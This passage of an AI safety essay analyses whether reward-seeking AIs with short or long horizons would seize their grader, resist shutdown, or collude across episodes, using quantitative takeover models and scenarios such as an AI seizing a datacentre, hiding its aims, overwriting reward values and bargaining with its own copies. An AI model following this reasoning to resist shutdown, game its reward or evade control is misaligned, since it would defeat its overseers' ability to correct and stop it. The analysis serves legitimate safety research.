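where γ′ is the impatient agent's discount factor. In the example, the recipe gives the impatient agent a reward of 4 just for reaching the waiting state. It pays the agent in advance for getting closer to something that the agent would otherwise have been too impatient to pursue.

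A reward-seeker with a short horizon may still behave differently from a patient one, because it wants the reward that its grader actually gives, and Proposition E.30 requires a different reward function. But developers could make such a change without meaning to. Carlsmith's supervisor does something similar by predicting how many gold coins an action will eventually bring and giving reward for them immediately. A grader might also give an AI credit for obtaining passwords, permissions or computing capacity, because these are signs of progress on a long task. An AI that cared only about its next few rewards would then have a reason to obtain them. The third premise of the short-horizon argument, that control of the reward channel brings reward mainly after the limit, therefore depends on when the grader gives reward as well as on how patient the AI is.

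### Random goals and particular goals

A reward-seeker has one particular goal, and theorems about most goals do not establish whether that goal favours having more options. Turner and colleagues point out that their results apply to individual reward functions as well as to random draws. But for an individual function, they prove only that at least as many of its permutations favour having more options as favour having fewer, so the function itself might favour fewer.

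David Thorstad (2026) calls this problem "motivational inertness" in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He imagines an agent that values shutdown at 3, each of two states in the left-hand room at 2, and each of two states in the right-hand room at 1. This agent will shut itself down. Swapping the values of shutdown and a state on the right produces an agent that goes right, and most such swaps produce an agent that avoids shutdown. But the original agent acts on its own values, so the swaps matter only if its training could easily have given it the swapped values instead.

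Thorstad doubts that it could, at least for an intelligent agent with reasonably good training. He compares the agent to himself, deciding whether to help an old lady across the street or rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to the options would make most permutations of his values favour a crime, but it wouldn't make him any more likely to commit one.

This seems right as an objection to counting permutations, but it does little to support the short-horizon argument, which starts by assuming that the AI wants reward for its own sake. Once we know the goal, we can calculate directly what protecting its reward channel would be worth to the AI, without counting permutations. Thorstad's hope that a capable AI would learn decent values is a reason to doubt the first premise, that the AI is a reward-seeker at all, but it has no bearing on whether a reward-seeker with a long horizon would be dangerous.

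A reward-seeker might also have other goals. Thorstad would find money useful but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He argues that to show that AIs threaten humanity, one must show that they would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering people, not just that power would help them or that they would pursue some of it. An AI with a mild desire for reward and strong scruples might never go that far, however patient it was.

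His evidence that AIs will have such scruples is weaker. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused on moral grounds. A reward-seeker would have given the same answer if it expected its graders to approve.

Thorstad also objects that the theorems get most of their force from modeling shutdown as a single state the agent cannot leave. He proposes replacing that state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in freely but never leave. In each one it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that entering it is optimal for most reward functions. Then either we can make agents safe by telling them about Dreamland, or a sensible agent will see that all of Dreamland's states are much the same, in which case counting states was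 always a poor guide to what agents will do. A reward-seeker would enter Dreamland, regardless of how many states it has, if it expected high reward there, and would otherwise stay out.

Preserving one's own options is also different from disempowering people. Thorstad cites Dmitri Gallow, who finds that if we assume very little about what an agent wants, we can show only that it will tend to preserve its options, preserve its current goals and leave less to chance. Gallow argues that disempowering humanity might even reduce an agent's options, since the agent would have fewer others to interact with. Cohen's reward-seeker is a more specific case, because it fights people for resources to stop them from possibly interfering with its reward and needs no general preference for keeping options open.

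An earlier critique, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024), objects that the theorems ignore the people who design AIs and choose their rewards. Turner and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but suggest that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), adds that a clever AI may know what its designers wanted and still not do it, because its own objective is different. Thorstad responds that the difficulty of choosing good rewards needs a separate argument, which the theorems do not supply. That is fair, but people who worry about reward-seekers do have such an argument. The first premise describes an AI that wants the score itself, and improving what the score measures would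 not necessarily change that.

The theorems also assume that the agent finds an optimal policy in a finite environment that it can observe completely. Turner and colleagues use a lottery to illustrate the problem with assuming optimality. Some sequence of choices would lead you to buy the winning ticket, so an optimal policy wins, but it would be odd to say that you have the power to win. They therefore define a second version of POWER based on the policies that an agent can actually find. In one environment with five possible final outcomes, two of them almost impossible to discover, an agent that acts at random has a POWER of 1/2 when γ = 1. Once it has learned to reach the three easy outcomes, its POWER is 3/4, and if it could find all five, it would be 5/6. Turner's thesis extends the power-seeking results to a wide range of decision-making procedures that are not optimal. This weakens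 the objection that real AIs fall short of optimality, but it does not solve the problem of predicting what one particular AI will do from what most possible AIs would do.

### Paying to stay switched on

Elliott Thornley has studied more directly when an agent would interfere with people's ability to switch it off. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) sets out one of Thornley's theorems, about an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, make a press less likely, or make a press more likely. Thornley assumes that the agent has consistent preferences, plans ahead by predicting its own later choices, and does not care about tampering with the button for its own sake. Such an agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and will try to cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one.

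The theorem requires only that the agent have a preference, and even a very impatient agent can have one. If the coding AI expects some reward tomorrow and would lose it by being off, it prefers to stay on, whether its γ is 0.5 or 0.999. Its patience affects how much it would give up to stay on.

Suppose it earns 0.8 a day while it is running and nothing after a shutdown. People may press the button tonight, and by interfering the AI can cut the chance of this from 60% to 10%. Interfering is then worth up to

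0.5 × 0.8 × γ/(1−γ)

At γ = 0.5 per day, this is 0.4, or half a day's reward. At γ = 0.9 it is 3.6, or four and a half days' reward, and at γ = 0.999 it is about 400, or 500 days' reward. So developers could deter the AI with γ = 0.5 by making it lose a day's reward immediately if it interferes. That loss would make almost no difference to the AI with γ = 0.999. If the AI cared only about reward received before tonight, it would have no preference about the button and would give up nothing.

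Thorstad's main objection to the theorem is that it leaves out the possibility of people asking the agent to shut down. He compares the agent to his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting off the ground than leave it, but drops it when told to. A request to shut down may similarly change what an agent prefers. The request is evidence that carrying on could be disastrous, and an agent that respects people's wishes has a further reason to comply. A pure reward-seeker would care about these reasons only insofar as they affected its reward. If the request came from the people who run the grader, the AI might infer that resisting would earn a low score, but this would matter to it only if the score arrived within its horizon. A short horizon can therefore weaken the threat of later punishment as well as the appeal of later power.

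Patience is an explicit condition in a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, which Thorstad also discusses. They consider an agent that has finished training and enters a state it has never seen before. One action shuts it down, and the others lead to more unfamiliar states. They assume that training determines the agent's behaviour only in the states it visited, and that every reward function consistent with this behaviour is equally likely. If the agent has learned a reward function that favours shutdown, we can swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for some state the agent can keep returning to. They prove that shutdown is no longer optimal after the swap if γ is high enough. With a low γ, shutdown might still be optimal, because the agent may have to give up reward on the way to the better state, as the coding AI would during its week-long takeover. When many such states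 are available, most of the equally likely reward functions lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

Thorstad rejects the assumption that all reward functions are equally likely. An agent that has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes, he says, will probably not steal an albino snake just because it never met one in training. Modern AIs learn general features of situations and apply them to new ones. This is less reassuring for a reward-seeker, because an AI that had learned to want reward in general would also carry that goal into new situations, including those where it could get more reward by avoiding shutdown.

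### Agents with a last step

Discounting never removes all concern for the future, but an episode can simply end. The choice between the short path and the long path works a little differently for an agent that adds up its rewards without discounting and stops after T steps. Travelling down the long path uses up k of those steps, so the long path is optimal with probability

(1 − k/T) × n/(n+1)

if k is less than T, and never optimal otherwise. With three outcomes, the episode must be more than three times as long as the delay before the long path is optimal for most reward functions. With a delay of seven days and an episode of 90 days the probability is about 69%. With a delay of seven days and an episode of one hour, it is zero.

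An agent that acts for a limited number of steps can still have good reason to take resources from others. An early model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, which Thorstad describes in detail, divides the universe into regions and gives an agent a fixed number of steps. The agent adds up its utility over all regions and steps without discounting. Suppose it does not care what happens in one region and can take resources from there without using up more than it gains. If it can get more utility by spending those resources elsewhere, every optimal strategy interferes with that region.

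Thorstad finds this unsurprising, since an agent that cares nothing for people will not treat them well. He compares this to how he treats coffee beans, which he cares little about and grinds up every morning. The result is more informative about a reward-seeker than about AIs in general, because a pure reward-seeker is indifferent to everything except reward. The last step protects people only if the resources would take too long to acquire and use.

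BoMAI, the theoretical agent that Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter designed, needs its sealed room as well as its episode limit because an episode limit alone doesn't restrict how quickly an agent can gain power. An unsealed agent with an hour to work might find a way to bribe or trick someone within ten minutes, or break into the computer that records its reward. The better it is at this, the smaller k becomes compared with T. Speed doesn't help BoMAI in the sealed room, because its episode ends before the door opens.

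The room would also not be enough without the episode limit, because the operator eventually leaves and remembers what the agent said. An agent that cared about later episodes could use one episode to persuade the operator to do something outside, then benefit in the next. BoMAI has nothing to gain from this because it maximises only the current episode's reward. However, influencing the operator can still increase that reward before the operator leaves. The design therefore removes the incentive to gain power over the outside world, but not every incentive to manipulate people.

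Some recent work tries to make agents neutral about how long they run, without making them impatient. In a 2026 study that Thorstad reviews, Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents to have preferences only between futures of the same length. Such an agent may prefer one five-step future to another, but has no preference between a five-step future and a two-step future. The agents collected coins on small grids and could press a button that changed how long the game lasted. Cullen and colleagues scored them on how many coins they collected, relative to the maximum possible in the time they had, and on how evenly they randomised between the available game lengths. The agents came close to the best possible score on both.

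If this worked in more capable systems, an AI could plan carefully over a long task and still have no reason to resist shutdown in order to get more time. But unlike a short horizon, this kind of neutrality doesn't stop the AI from caring about later reward within a run of a given length. If it were going to run for a year, it could still gain from spending the first week taking control of its grader.

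Thorstad objects that this neutrality makes an agent give up reward. In one example, a game lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button, which adds three more steps and lets it collect an extra coin. An ordinary agent presses the button, but a neutral agent does so only about half the time, and would do the same if the extra steps were worth a thousand coins.

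## How long the reward channel must stay protected

The coding AI was certain to succeed if it tried to take over its grader, and nobody was going to cut off its reward if it kept working. But people might shut down or replace a real AI however well it behaved, and its attempt to seize the reward channel might fail. A short horizon makes the risk of shutdown or replacement less important to the AI, because most of the days on which people might interrupt it lie beyond that horizon. Whether this is enough to keep the AI cooperative depends on its chance of seizing the channel successfully, how much reward it is missing, and how long its reward can still be changed.

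### A model with two risks

A simple model illustrates this with numbers, which are not estimates for any real system. While people control the reward channel, the AI earns a reward of q per day, out of a maximum of 1. Each day it also faces an interruption risk h, the chance that people cut off its reward permanently. The AI can instead try to seize the channel, which takes no time. With probability p it succeeds and gets a reward of 1 every day forever. If it fails, it gets nothing from then on. The AI knows all these numbers, cares only about its expected discounted reward, and has no help from other copies of itself or outside parties.

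If the AI cooperates, the chance that it is still earning reward after t days is (1−h)ᵗ, so that day's reward is worth qγᵗ(1−h)ᵗ to it now. Adding up all the days gives q/(1−γ(1−h)). Trying to seize the channel is worth p/(1−γ). Seizing is therefore better when

p > q(1−γ) / (1−γ(1−h))

Suppose the AI already gets full reward (q = 1), so it can gain only by protecting that reward. Suppose also that h is 0.001 a day, or one interruption every 1,000 days on average. The table shows the chance of success the AI would need, and how long it would have to control the reward channel to get 99% of what permanent control is worth to it.

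| γ per day | Effective horizon | Chance of success needed | Time to collect 99% of the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 days | 99% | 44 days |
| 0.99 | 100 days | 91% | 15 months |
| 0.999 | 1,000 days | 50% | 13 years |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 days | 9% | 126 years |

At γ = 0.9, the chance of an interruption within the effective horizon is only about 1%, so the AI has almost nothing to protect itself against. At γ = 0.9999, an interruption within the horizon is nearly certain, and the AI would accept a one-in-ten chance of success. The interruption risk, h, matters as much as patience. If h were 0.01 a day, the AI with γ = 0.99 would need only a 50% chance of success.

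The last column helps predict what kind of takeover to expect. Cohen's agent, with its fortress against asteroids and cosmic rays, is very patient. An AI with γ = 0.9 would get nearly everything it wanted by keeping people away from the grader for six weeks. That might do serious damage, but the AI would have little reason to permanently prevent people from taking the grader back.

### What an attempt costs

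*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) uses a closely related model. Its agent also has a discount factor and a fixed chance of shutdown at each step, and it can confront people at a cost C. The paper assumes that confrontation always succeeds, after which the agent keeps its normal reward and faces no further risk of shutdown. With a normal reward of 1 and a shutdown risk of 0.001 a day, confronting people is worth about 0.09 days' reward at γ = 0.9, 9 days' reward at γ = 0.99 and 9,100 days' reward at γ = 0.9999, before subtracting C. The paper represents an aligned agent as one whose C is larger than any possible gain, because confrontation would violate its values. A pure reward-seeker has no such values, so its C can only consist of lost reward.

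Suppose an attempt takes ten days, during which the AI earns nothing. The AI then needs a chance of success 1/γ¹⁰ times as high as before. At γ = 0.99 the required chance is 100.6%, so the attempt is never worth making. At γ = 0.9999 it is still only about 9%.

However, the AI may be able to prepare while it carries on with its ordinary work. If it loses no reward and takes on no extra risk by doing so, the length of the preparation does not affect its choice between attacking and not attacking. Over k days of preparation, the AI earns the same reward whether or not it plans to attack afterward, and it discounts everything that follows by the same factor, γᵏ(1−h)ᵏ. An AI with γ = 0.99 therefore needs a 91% chance of success for an attempt to be worthwhile, whether the attempt is today or next year. Delay alone also did not deter the impatient agent in the branching example.

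The preparation would be worthwhile only if it sacrificed almost no expected reward, though. For an AI with γ = 0.99 and full reward, even guaranteed success in a year's time is worth less than four hours' reward today. A small extra chance of getting caught, or slightly worse work in the meantime, would deter it.

Two of the model's assumptions are doubtful. The first is that an AI loses everything if its attempt fails. If people noticed only one failed attempt in ten, and the AI could otherwise go back to work without consequences, the chance of success it needs at γ = 0.99 would fall from 91% to 50%. At γ = 0.9 it would fall only to 92%. The second is that a successful AI is permanently safe from interruption, which makes seizing the channel look better than it is. If control reduced the interruption risk to 0.0001 a day instead of zero, an AI with γ = 0.9999 would need an 18% chance of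 success instead of 9%. If control left the risk unchanged, the AI could gain only by giving itself a higher reward.

### More reward now

That second motive depends much less on patience. If the AI earns only 0.2 a day under human control, then at γ = 0.99 and h = 0.001 it needs an 18% chance of success, compared with 91% when it earns full reward.

This is because the gain has two parts, a higher daily reward and protection from interruption. At γ = 0.99, permanent full reward is worth 100 days of full reward. Raising the daily reward from 0.2 to 1 provides 80 of those 100, and removing the risk of interruption provides about 2. At γ = 0.9, permanent full reward is worth only 10 days, of which the higher daily reward provides 8 and protection provides 0.02. The heavier discounting makes protection worth almost nothing, but the higher daily reward still provides 80% of the total. Even an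 AI with γ = 0, which cares only about today, would try to seize the channel if its chance of success were above 20% and the higher reward arrived today.

The third premise of the short-horizon argument, that most of the benefit of lasting control comes after the limit, could therefore be true even if the fourth, that nothing inside the limit makes seizing control worth the risk, is false. A short horizon protects people well from an AI that is already getting nearly everything it wants, but much less well from one that is doing badly.

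There is reason to expect q to be below 1. In *Without specific countermeasures* (Cold Takes, 2022), the researcher Ajeya Cotra imagines a company, Magma, that trains a very capable model, Alex, largely on human ratings of its work. Magma can't always give Alex the maximum reward, because training improves a model only if better work earns more. People will also sometimes give good work a low score by mistake. If Alex controlled its own reward, it could have the maximum every time. Cotra expects that as Alex becomes more capable relative to people, its odds of success will at some point be good enough that attempting a takeover has a higher expected reward than continuing to cooperate.

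In the model, p rises until it crosses the threshold. For an impatient AI, the threshold is roughly q, the share of the maximum reward it already receives. Making such an AI even more impatient barely moves the threshold. Giving it more reward, or making an attempt slower or less likely to work, has a much larger effect.

### Episodes with a fixed end

With n days of its episode left, an on-episode reward-seeker expects to earn q(1−(1−h)ⁿ)/h by cooperating and pn by trying to seize the channel. It therefore needs

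p > q(1−(1−h)ⁿ) / (nh)

If the AI earns full reward and h = 0.001, an attempt needs a 99.6% chance of success to be worthwhile when ten days are left, but only 10% when 10,000 days are left. These figures are close to those for discounting agents with effective horizons of the same length. If the AI earns only 0.2 a day, the thresholds fall to about 20% and 2%. An attempt that takes ten days is pointless in a ten-day episode, whatever its chance of success, but the delay barely reduces its appeal in a 10,000-day episode.

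This calculation assumes a reward every day, whereas developers usually give a language model a single reward at the end of an episode. A cooperative AI then gets q if nobody interrupts it before the end, and an AI that seizes the channel in time gets 1. So the condition becomes

p > q(1−h)ⁿ

Replacing daily rewards with a single final score removes one of the main deterrents to a takeover attempt. An AI rewarded daily for its work loses ten days of reward if it spends ten days on a takeover. With a single final score, it loses no reward during the attempt, and if it succeeds it can set the score itself, however little of the assigned work it has done. The length of the attempt then matters only if the episode might end first.

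### Minutes, months and scores that are never final

How long the reward has to be safe depends on what the AI takes its reward to be. At one extreme, an AI works for an hour and then receives a score. If the interruption risk is 0.001 a day, the chance of an interruption during that hour is about 1 in 24,000. An AI that expected the maximum score would try to seize power only if its chance of success were above 99.996%.

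An AI that expected a low score might well tamper with the grader, but it would not have to control the grader for long. Redwood Research describes an AI that wants a high value for the reward that the training software uses to update it. If a software bug let it overwrite this number, it would do so even if its code still failed the tests and the log still recorded a low score. The new number has to stay in place only until the software has computed the update. The AI needs a few minutes when nobody is looking, and permanent power over people would not help it get this reward.

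A deployment that lasts months is more dangerous. If an AI regards a 180-day deployment as a single episode with one score at the end, the same interruption risk gives it an 84% chance of reaching the end. It therefore needs an 84% chance of success if it expects full marks, or 42% if it expects half marks. More importantly, it has six months to improve its odds, during which it could learn how its developers monitor it, obtain passwords and wait for a good moment.

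A long episode also gives the AI a reason to hide what it wants. Carlsmith points out that a model that cares only about the current episode may still pretend to be more benign than it is if people would otherwise shut it down or modify it before the episode ends. When episodes are long, this deception can closely resemble a schemer's long-term planning.

Redwood Research therefore suggests giving such AIs smaller jobs. If a company tells an AI to "advance the frontier of AI capabilities", the AI may consider drastic ways of succeeding. The company could divide the work among many AIs, each with a narrow task, such as using a small part of the budget to make one stage of training more data-efficient. The AIs would coordinate less well, much as bureaucracy makes large organisations less efficient, so companies may not do this until they have seen egregious misbehaviour.

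Dividing up the work helps only if the AI treats each piece as a separate episode, and training may lead it not to. Companies may want to keep training their AIs on the work they do in deployment. Redwood Research thinks that if companies reward each action by its estimated contribution to the success of the whole deployment, the AI might come to treat the whole deployment as its current episode. An AI that works on hundreds of small tasks could then have the same reason to sacrifice one of them for a takeover as an AI with a single enormous task.

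Even a very short task can have an unlimited horizon if, as Carlsmith warned, people revise its score later. Suppose developers find out in March that an AI cheated in January. An obvious response, which Cold Takes includes among Magma's simple safety measures, is to change the reward for the January episode to a large negative number and train the model on the corrected score. Developers could do the same for ordinary work, giving every task a provisional score immediately so that training need not wait, then revising it as they learn more about how the work turned out.

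An AI that expects its score to be revised after a careful audit in six months has less reason to fool whoever is checking its work today, and it learns to care whether its plans work out. But it may also accept a low score today if it expects to get control of the records and raise the score later.

If the chance of a harmful revision stayed at 0.001 a day, a perfect score would have a 69% chance of surviving for a year and less than a 3% chance of surviving for ten years. Because the score would almost certainly be lost eventually, an AI that cared only about the permanent record would prefer any real chance of seizing the record for good to leaving it alone. The risk in ordinary record-keeping is lower, since people rarely go back to old scores. If there were only a 5% chance that anyone would ever lower this one, a takeover would need a better than 95% chance of success to be worth attempting.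 Before a takeover, the total chance of revision therefore matters more than how long revision remains possible.

After a takeover, how long the AI must protect its reward channel matters a great deal, because people would have a strong reason to change the score. Cotra describes Alex seizing the datacentre by force, editing the record, and then defending the building against people who want to take it back and enter a very negative reward. If Alex wanted certain people to enter a high number, it could take them hostage, but it would then have to hold off their rescuers. If it wanted people to keep believing that it was doing well, it would have to control everything they could see of its work for as long as their beliefs mattered to it. In each case, an AI that began with a short task would need lasting power.

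Carlsmith does not count an AI that wants its score never to change as a true on-episode reward-seeker, although he considers the two closely related. The distinction is useful for analysis, but developers can't rely on it, because the two would behave identically in training until someone revised a score. Developers could reduce the problem by making scores final after a fixed time. Redwood Research has a related idea for AIs that monitor other AIs, which is to not keep the records needed to train on those episodes later. The drawback is that developers lose a way to correct their own mistakes.

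### Early and badly prepared attempts

An impatient AI has less reason to seize the reward channel, but also less reason to wait for a good opportunity. Suppose an AI earns 0.2 a day and has an interruption risk of 0.001 a day. It can attack today with a 30% chance of success, in 100 days with a 60% chance, or in a year with a 95% chance. It works normally until it attacks. The table gives the value of each plan in days of full reward.

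| Plan | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack today (30%) | **3.0** | 30.0 | 3,000 |
| Attack in 100 days (60%) | 2.0 | **32.0** | 5,390 |
| Attack in a year (95%) | 2.0 | 19.6 | **6,420** |
| Never attack | 2.0 | 18.2 | 182 |

The most impatient AI attacks immediately and will probably fail, while the most patient one cooperates for a year and then almost certainly wins if nobody has interrupted it by then. An on-episode reward-seeker with ten days left in its episode is in much the same position as the impatient AI, because a better opportunity in three months would come after the episode ends.

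An AI that expects to fail its task may act even more rashly. Its q is close to zero, so a 5% chance of tampering successfully is better than submitting bad work. Redwood Research predicts "brazen, egregious" attempts to rescue an episode that is going badly. It expects such AIs to be noticeable at first, because most of them have to act during the current episode or task, their only opportunity, and they often won't care whether people find out afterwards.

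An impatient AI is easy to notice, which arguably helps safety more than its reduced motive for takeover does. People can learn from a clumsy attempt that fails, whereas a patient AI may give them nothing to learn from until it is too late. But this advantage depends on the early attempts failing. If 100 AIs try independently, each with a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. The developers need to stop or change the system after the first few failures, before further attempts make a success likely.

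Redwood Research worries that an AI's misbehaviour may never be incriminating enough to make anyone pause, especially if it worsens gradually. Developers under competitive pressure may also just train the model not to repeat whatever they caught it doing. According to Cold Takes, punishing this misbehaviour would teach Alex, a hypothetical AI, to avoid any bad action that people could later detect and punish. A quick takeover that left people unable to change its reward would still be worthwhile for Alex, so the punishment would favour a version of Alex that waited for a chance to take over.

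### Taking by force what people would give away

A reward-seeker wants something its developers can easily provide, since they can type in a 1 as easily as a 0. It may therefore seem to have little reason to overthrow anyone. Carlsmith compares a model that wants as many paperclips as possible across all of time and space with one that wants between three and five paperclips before 5 p.m. today. The second can get more than 99% of what it wants without doing anything destructive, and an on-episode reward-seeker is usually closer to the second. He adds that modest goals can still lead to surprising behaviour under intense enough optimisation. For example, an AI that wants to be sure it has solved a maths problem correctly might use huge amounts of computing power to check its answer repeatedly.

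Redwood Research calls its version of this worry "outcome enforcement". It shares some of the doubt that wanting reward on one episode would directly motivate an AI to take over the world. But a goal that takes few resources to achieve can still be worth securing by force if that is more reliable than depending on people, who are unpredictable and might be in a chaotic struggle for power. An AI that cares about its reward over a long period would find it especially hard to trust them, since they might later build far more powerful AIs and stop looking after its interests.

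Taking over might also require less open force than the phrase suggests. Redwood Research imagines earlier AIs spending years making their work look better than it is, until the developers no longer know what is happening in their own project. A later AI could then disempower the developers by quietly steering the project in a direction they would not have chosen.

In the model, however small h is, an attempt is worthwhile at some success probability p below 1, provided that it involves giving up no reward and the AI cares at all about what comes after today. An AI with γ = 0.9 and full reward needs a 99% chance of success, which a sufficiently superhuman AI might have. So a short horizon does not rule out outcome enforcement by a sufficiently capable AI. But it makes the gain so small that a slight loss of reward could outweigh it. For the AI with γ = 0.9, even certain success would be worth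 only about a tenth of one day's reward, so an attempt that meant two or three hours without reward would not be worthwhile. Redwood Research's argument is therefore much stronger for AIs that expect low rewards or care about reward far into the future than for an impatient AI that people already treat well.

That suggests treating the AI well. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) proposes that developers satisfy most of an AI's wants that take few resources to satisfy, as long as they don't catch it undermining their control. The essay compares this to feeding people. People can be hungry and still be good, even though hunger didn't evolve to make them good, but almost anyone would lie or steal if they had no other way to eat.

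In the essay's version of Cotra's story, developers learn that Alex would not give up a guaranteed reward of 1 for anything with more than a 1% risk of getting 0. They then give it a reward of 1 after every task in which they don't catch it subverting them, plus a small bonus for good work. They can also compute the training update that Alex wants and then not use the updated model. Alex should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is higher than the share of its wants that the developers promise to satisfy, multiplied by its confidence that they will keep the promise. If they promise 99% and Alex trusts them completely, the threshold is 99%, but it falls to about 69% if Alex thinks there is a 30% chance that they will break the promise.

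Rewarding the AI and shortening its horizon work best together. In the model, increasing q from 0.2 to 0.99 at γ = 0.99 raises the chance of success the AI needs from 18% to 90%. At γ = 0.9999, the same increase raises it only from about 2% to 9%, because a patient AI has a lot to lose if people eventually stop rewarding it. The developers would have to convince it that they would keep rewarding it for decades, whereas an AI that cares only about the next fortnight needs to trust them only for that long.

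The essay describes other weaknesses in the offer. An AI may be overconfident and attempt a takeover that is unlikely to succeed. It may not believe the offer, since its developers control so much of what it sees and learns. It may have more ambitious goals as well, and could concentrate on those once it no longer has to worry about its score. It might also work less hard once most of its reward is guaranteed.

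Finding out what an AI wants is difficult too. The proposed method is to run honest experiments in which the AI chooses between a guaranteed payment and a high chance of whatever cheap thing it wants most. When Redwood Research tried this informally on Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, it mostly denied having such preferences, and when it did choose, it took a guaranteed donation to charity. Redwood Research does not expect payment to restrain an AI that is vastly more powerful than humanity. It hopes to extend the period in which the AI does better by cooperating, and to get more honest safety research from it during that time.

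## Cooperation between episodes and payments promised for later

A coding AI with hour-long episodes gains nothing from a week-long takeover, but a week contains 168 such episodes, and a company may run thousands of copies of the same model at once. In each episode, the AI could do an hour's share of the work and leave the rest to other episodes. The short-horizon argument covers only one episode at a time, so it might not rule out this kind of takeover.

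### Why on-episode reward-seekers have no shared goal

An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible can count on its copies to help, because a paperclip made by any of them serves its goal equally well. Two on-episode reward-seekers with identical weights want different things, because each wants a high score for its own episode. Redwood Research uses the term "terminal allies" for the actions that unconditionally work towards the same thing as a given action. A schemer's terminal allies include all its copies' actions, while an on-episode reward-seeker's terminal allies are all in the current episode.

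This makes a reward-seeker a fairly promising monitor for a copy of itself, since hiding the copy's misbehaviour would risk a low score and bring the monitor no reward. But it would stay honest only where it expected honesty to be rewarded.

Some training methods score several copies' attempts at the same task and reinforce each attempt according to how it compares with the rest. A model trained this way might become motivated to outscore the other attempts. Redwood Research thinks such an AI might be less likely to collude.

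A beyond-episode reward-seeker that cares about every copy with its weights has no such conflict. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward* (2026) treats this kind of AI as essentially a schemer and expects its instances to cooperate in a takeover. On-episode reward-seekers would have to take over within one episode or make a deal across episodes.

The bargain works only if whoever ends up in control can raise the scores of finished episodes and chooses to do so. The helpers must expect this while they are still working, and must care about reward that arrives after they have finished. Each helper must also do better by helping than by leaving the work to others.

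### Parfit's hitchhiker

The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a traveller stranded in the desert. A driver who is good at reading people offers a lift in return for money once they reach town. A purely selfish traveller will have no reason to pay after arriving. The driver sees this and leaves, so the traveller stays in the desert despite being willing at that moment to pay a great deal for the lift.

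The AI in the last episode of the takeover is like the traveller after reaching town. It controls the grader and can give itself full marks. The 167 earlier episodes made this possible, but raising their scores would not raise its own. If the AI foresees this in the earlier episodes, it has no reason to help with the takeover. Redwood Research describes this problem for separate actions within one episode, and the same problem arises between episodes.

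Whether an agent pays depends partly on how it makes decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that causal decision theory evaluates an option by what choosing it would cause, not by what choosing it would be evidence for. Paying after the lift brings the selfish traveller no benefit, so the theory recommends keeping the money.

Reinforcement learning seems to push models towards this way of deciding. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports that Kimi, a language model from Moonshot, became more favourable to causal decision theory after training on a game between copies. Two copies that both cooperate get one point each, and two that both defect get nothing. If only one defects, it gets two points and the other loses one. The grader takes a group of attempts and scores each by its expected points against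 another attempt drawn at random from the group. In a group of eleven attempts where six cooperate, cooperating scores 0 and defecting scores 1.2. Defecting does better in any mixed group, so training reinforces it, even though the copies would all be better off if they all cooperated.

In a March 2026 essay, Redwood Research argued that on-episode reward-seekers would probably reason causally in new situations too, breaking promises that nothing enforced and defecting against their own copies. Training would tend to remove any tendency to give up reward on the current episode to cooperate with other episodes. Redwood acknowledged a gap in the general case, since an agent could act like a causal reasoner during training while reasoning differently, just as it could pretend to be aligned.

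An AI that treated its own choice as evidence about its copies' choices might still cooperate, because if it helps, its copies in the other 167 episodes probably help too. *Non-myopia stories* lists trade between AIs, possibly without any causal contact, as one way an otherwise myopic model might come to behave non-myopically.

### Why repayment might happen anyway

Redwood Research does not find the hitchhiker problem very reassuring, because reciprocating would be extremely easy for the AI. The traveller has to give up real money, whereas an AI that controls the grader only has to enter 167 numbers and already has the highest reward it can get. A slight regard for other episodes could be enough to make it reciprocate, as could a habit of accepting deals in which others gain a lot and it loses almost nothing.

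The argument from causal decision theory does not rule out such a habit. Training removes cooperative tendencies when they lower the score, and this one might rarely lower it. A perfectly selfish AI would still have no positive reason to pay, but a real model is unlikely to be perfectly selfish.

The helpers would not need to be certain of repayment either. Suppose an episode earns 0.8 for honest work, or 0.75 if it spends part of the hour helping with the takeover. If the takeover succeeds and the winner repays it, its score rises to 1. Helping is worthwhile when

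0.25 × chance of success × chance of repayment > 0.05

so the two chances multiplied together must exceed 20%. If the takeover has an even chance of success, a helper needs to be only 40% confident of repayment. An episode that would otherwise have earned 0.99 has less to gain. For the same loss of 0.05, the two chances multiplied together would have to exceed 83%. Treating the AI well therefore makes it harder to recruit as well as less inclined to attempt a takeover alone.

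The chance of success also depends on how many of the AIs in different episodes help. Each has a reason to help if it expects the others to, but the plan never starts if they all expect each other to refuse. A change in what the AIs expect could therefore matter even if what they want stayed the same.

### Free riders

This calculation assumed that the winner would repay only helpers. If it rewarded everyone, each episode would prefer the others to take the risks. Suppose each of the 168 episodes can add 1/168 to the chance of success, and the others have already raised it to 50%. Staying out is worth 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9. Helping is worth about 0.876, because one more contribution hardly changes the chance of success.

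Redwood Research suggests that the winner could try to reward each contributor according to how much it helped, but its judgements might be badly flawed. If it rewarded 70% of helpers and, by mistake, half of those who stayed out, staying out would still be slightly better than helping (0.85 against 0.84). If it rewarded 90% of helpers and only 30% of the others, helping would be better than staying out (0.86 against 0.83).

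Free riding also matters less if the takeover is a relay in which every hour's work is necessary, because an episode that stays out ruins the plan and loses its own chance of repayment. But a relay is fragile. If each of the 168 episodes independently does its part 99% of the time, all of them do so only 18% of the time. Any one of them might also earn more by reporting the plan.

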